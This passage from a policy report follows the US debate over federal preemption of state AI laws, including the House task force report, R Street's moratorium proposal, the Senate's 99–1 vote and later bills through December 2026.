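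This criticism is largely fair. The task force told agencies to understand how AI produces discrimination and protect people from it, but did not specify what a company must do or what happens if it refuses. The Lawyers' Committee already had a bill to recommend, the AI Civil Rights Act. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had advised the task force, wanted regular testing and a ban on biased AI. Still, Wiley thought civil society groups had improved the report, and the American Civil Liberties Union praised the task force's caution on free speech and open models.

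Thierer was glad that the task force had avoided sweeping mandates, but these critics thought that its concern about discrimination would change little without some mandates.

### Catastrophic risk

The interviewer, Kevin Frazier, also raised the usual argument for taking catastrophic risks seriously, that even a small chance of human extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so great. Thierer dismissed such fears as "hypothetical Chicken Little scenarios" with "no basis in reality". He then turned to the harm regulation could do. He said SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on the most advanced models, would have hurt small companies and open-source developers. That is a serious objection to the bill, but it does not answer the argument Frazier raised, which depends on the size of the possible loss and not on whether it has already happened.

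Thierer's position shifted somewhat after the export controls of June 2026. He then wanted a federal law on the safety of the most advanced models, though mainly to restrain the executive branch.

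## Why did R Street object to the House report on state AI laws, and what followed?

Thierer liked most of the House report but thought it did almost nothing about state AI laws. He had asked the task force in person for "serious preemption", but its only recommendation on the subject was a study. On the Lawfare podcast, he called that "chickening out".

### What the task force recommended

The task force devoted a chapter to preemption. It found that Congress could use preemption for various purposes, but that doing so raised complex legal and policy questions and required precise definitions. It recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already affect AI in different sectors, but did not ask Congress to override any state law.

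The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted a single national framework, read the chapter very differently. In *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision*, Omaar and Castro praised the task force for "calling for federal preemption" and for making a strong case against the patchwork of state laws. The text does not support their reading, because the task force described what preemption could do without recommending it. Thierer was right that it asked only for a study.

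"Chickening out" is still a little harsh, because a study was probably the most that the task force, which was evenly split between the parties, could agree on. Thierer told Frazier and colleagues that he got "a very icy reception" when he urged preemption at the closed session. By his account, Obernolte, the chair, had wanted some form of it from the start, and Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, "kind of gets this", but hardly anyone else was interested. Thierer had also read nearly all of the more than 100 AI bills then pending in Congress and did not remember one that mentioned preemption.

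### Ceilings and floors

Thierer had asked for ceiling preemption, which bars states from going further than the federal rule. The alternative, floor preemption, lets states add to a federal minimum.

Suppose Congress required companies that sell hiring software to test it for racial bias once a year, and Colorado wanted a test every six months. Under floor preemption, Colorado could require the extra test, but no state could excuse a company from the annual one. Under ceiling preemption, Colorado could not, and a company that met the federal rule could sell its software in all 50 states. Thierer prefers a ceiling because a floor would still let every state add its own requirements.

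Federal law already contains some ceilings on state regulation. The medical device law, which Thierer has cited as a precedent, bars states from setting requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. But the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices, so the ceiling comes with a federal standard. Much of the later argument was about whether Congress should limit state AI laws before there was a federal standard for AI.

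### The case for one national rule

Thierer starts from the fact that software crosses state lines. A company in Texas can serve customers in Ohio with a model trained in California, and he thinks neither commerce nor speech should stop at a state border. An R Street Institute essay compares state AI rules to an Iowa law that banned 65-foot trucks from the state's roads. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1981, in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways*. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows that courts can strike down a state law that burdens national trade too heavily, even if Congress does nothing. Thierer responds that Congress should not wait for the courts.

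He then points to the number of state measures. On the podcast he described a patchwork of more than 700 laws "moving in the states", but these were mostly bills. R Street itself counted 743 AI bills introduced in the states in 2024 (Thierer, 2025, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*). States enacted far fewer. Fu and Phillips-Robins put the total at 107 laws in 41 states that year in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). Most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, 17 dealt with political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. Few of these laws would make a software company redesign its product for each state.

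His next point, about compliance costs, is better supported. State bills on AI discrimination define terms such as "consequential decisions" and "reasonable care" inconsistently, and some also define AI itself differently. A large company can pay lawyers to sort out the differences, but a start-up may decide not to sell in some states. When Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI law in May 2024, he warned of "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a national approach.

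But the argument about small firms does not apply to every bill. The main example of duplicated work in Frazier and Thierer (2025), *1,000 AI Bills*, is New York's RAISE Act, which would have made developers pay for an annual outside audit. If several states passed similar acts, developers might need different auditors and tests in each. But the RAISE Act was aimed at developers of very large models, so most of that cost would fall on companies like OpenAI and Google.

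Thierer concludes that only Congress can fix the problem, because the Constitution gives it the lead role in interstate commerce. He cites federal laws that already limit the states on telecommunications, airlines and railroads. He concedes that one of state officials' leading arguments is that they have to act because Congress won't.

### The case for letting states experiment

On the podcast, Frazier challenged Thierer with an argument he attributed to David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, that states should try out different rules so that Congress can pick the best ones before it acts.

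Rubenstein does make that argument in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025). He thinks states can run experiments in parallel that show what works, for whom and at what cost, whereas a single national rule may come too early or too late. But he goes further than Frazier's summary. He thinks Americans are far from agreeing on what AI policy should achieve, and that until they do, dividing power between governments stops any one institution from controlling the outcome. So he sees some friction between the states and the federal government as useful in itself, even if Congress never adopts a state's rule.

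Rubenstein also thinks the technology industry is partly to blame for the patchwork, because its lobbying against federal rules gives states a reason to write their own. He doubts that states will produce 50 unrelated sets of rules, since their lawmakers share model bills and coordinate through working groups. Frazier and Thierer's own article supports him on this, as it describes a group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. Frazier and Thierer dislike the law, but companies would face fewer conflicting rules if the effort succeeded.

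In September 2025, Thierer responded to the argument that states can serve as laboratories for AI policy in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee (Thierer (2025), *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). He argued that they cannot do so when one or two large states set the rules for everyone. If California imposes a strict requirement, companies may follow it everywhere, and a state that wanted lighter rules would never find out how they worked.

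This objection is serious, but it fits poorly with his warning about 50 conflicting regimes. If every company follows California's rule, the complaint is that this one rule is too strict, not that rules conflict. Both problems could exist for different kinds of law, but they call for different remedies.

Fu and Phillips-Robins found a precedent for the problem of one strict state setting rules for the whole country. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Other states were considering similar laws, and less than a month after Vermont's took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. They concluded that Congress can act quickly when a state does impose its policy on a national industry. In September 2025, they did not think any state had done that for AI. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law, and it had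 already postponed the start date to June 2026.

### Preemption without a federal standard

Critics also objected that preemption alone would leave nobody making rules for AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that Congress usually replaces the state laws it removes, and that under Supreme Court precedent it cannot bar states from legislating in a field without also creating a federal scheme regulating private conduct there.

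The closest thing to an exception is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress cut federal regulation of airlines and stopped states from replacing it with their own. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, pointed out that the act covered only rates, routes and services. A ban on all state laws about AI systems would be more like a ban on all state laws about airplanes.

R Street's answer, which Thierer had given since 2023, is that existing law already covers AI, so there would be no gap. Frazier and Thierer added that Congress could later require some transparency from the most advanced developers, but they called those details "secondary" to taking the power away from the states.

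That answer works for some harms, such as a landlord using software to turn away Black tenants, which civil rights law would already cover. It is much weaker for risks that no older law was written to address. No general federal law in 2025 made a developer publish its safety tests or report a dangerous failure in a new model, and a state that wanted those rules would have had to wait for Congress. Thierer's own description of Congress gives little reason to expect a short wait.

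### The moratorium fails in the Senate

Thierer had first proposed the learning period moratorium in 2024. He explained his reasons in a filing of 3 April 2025 to a House working group on data privacy. He would have preferred Congress to preempt state barriers outright, but he doubted that it could agree on what a national framework should contain. He called the moratorium "a way out of this predicament". His proposal therefore allowed from the start that there might be no federal standard while the moratorium was in force.

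At a minimum, Thierer wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of the most advanced models. He also asked Congress to consider blocking new laws like Colorado's. He added another precedent, a 2004 law that delays federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2028, but still did not say how long the AI moratorium should last.

By then more than 900 AI bills had been introduced in 2025, more than in all of 2024. The total reached 1,000 in early May, when Frazier and Thierer published their article. These included some federal bills and some they liked, such as proposals to study the government's use of AI and a Montana law protecting a "right to compute". They argued that most state bills tried to regulate in advance. They would have allowed few exceptions to preemption, such as local policing and a state government's own use of AI in education. Thierer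 no longer gave insurance as an example, though he had been willing to leave it to the states a year earlier.

That month House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. Rubenstein traces the provision to Thierer's 2024 proposal to pause new rules at every level of government. The House version, however, did not restrict federal agencies, and it would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws they already had.

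Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because it could pass the Senate without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The bill was also long enough for members to miss things. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted after voting for it that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no had she known.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for technology infrastructure. Members of both parties opposed it, including 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators. Cruz then reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who was worried about children's safety and privacy. Inside Privacy, a legal news site, reported that they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal fell apart during the final round of voting.

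Early on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Axios (2025) reported. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove it after the deal failed. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, identified Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the one senator who voted against removal. According to Rubenstein, Tillis's vote was reportedly a mistake, because he opposed the whole budget bill.

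Blackburn's explanation resembled the objection that there was no federal standard. She said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

### A narrower proposal

When Thierer testified that September, he still offered the moratorium as an option but also set out a more detailed plan for preemption, which treated developing AI separately from using it. Congress would stop states from regulating the most advanced models and from requiring audits or impact assessments before a company could release a system. States could still punish harmful uses through laws that apply to everyone. For example, Colorado could not make a developer assess its hiring software for bias before selling it, but it could act against an employer that used the software to discriminate.

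The plan also partly filled the gap. Thierer wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of advanced models, and said Congress could give them more power and money to do it. He argued that state officials lacked the expertise and classified information needed for the job. But he did not say what developers would have to do, so the plan still lacked a federal standard.

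Fu and Phillips-Robins agreed with part of this. They thought the case for national rules was strongest for the development of large models, which companies build once at great cost and sell everywhere. But they wanted to start with federal transparency requirements, perhaps preempting state law on that subject, and thought blanket preemption was probably unnecessary for now. Their approach is more convincing, because Congress would know what it was putting in place of the state laws it removed.

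### Did the patchwork arrive?

In December 2024 Thierer predicted that 2025 would bring "the mother of all technocratic regulatory patchworks". He was right about the number of bills, but the laws enacted are a better test. Without a count for 2025 comparable to the 107 enacted in 2024, the 2025 laws have to be judged by their content.

The prediction looks exaggerated for the broadest laws. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's. Texas narrowed its version so that it mainly confirmed that existing discrimination law applied to AI, banned intentionally using AI to violate constitutional rights, and required state agencies to disclose their own use of AI. In September, Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that the "much-feared chaos" had not materialized.

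Thierer was closer to right about the most advanced models. Later that month California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of these models to disclose safety testing and report incidents, and New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, which was vetoed a year earlier, because it dropped the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Still, the argument for a single national standard is most persuasive here, because two of the largest states were now writing rules for the same few companies.

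### Executive action and the 2026 bills

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass preemption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump acted without them, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

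EPIC, the privacy group that had criticized the Senate roadmap, has since fought every federal attempt at preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) gives its position in the title. EPIC is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. Its claim about agencies is too broad, because a federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it the authority. But Congress has passed no general AI law giving an agency that power.

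The White House therefore still needed legislation, and in a 2026 framework it asked Congress for a national AI law that would override state rules. An ordinary bill would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and the response to a bipartisan proposal that June showed that those votes would be hard to get.

Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, wrote the proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported on it the day it came out. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*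 (2026).

The draft answered the gap objection better than the 2025 moratorium had, because it would replace state rules with an actual federal requirement. It also used the distinction between development and use that Thierer had recommended. But it required audits, and he had criticized government auditing of AI since 2024. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and labor unions and consumer groups opposed it too. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

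By September many lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick way to pass a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had not reached a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

In early December 2026 state AI laws were still in force, and Congress had passed no general law to preempt them. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think it could lead to a federal standard. A standard for AI alone would not meet Blackburn's condition, because she wanted federal laws on children's safety and online privacy first. It might not satisfy Thierer either, because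 a Democratic Congress could set minimum standards and let California and New York keep stricter rules.
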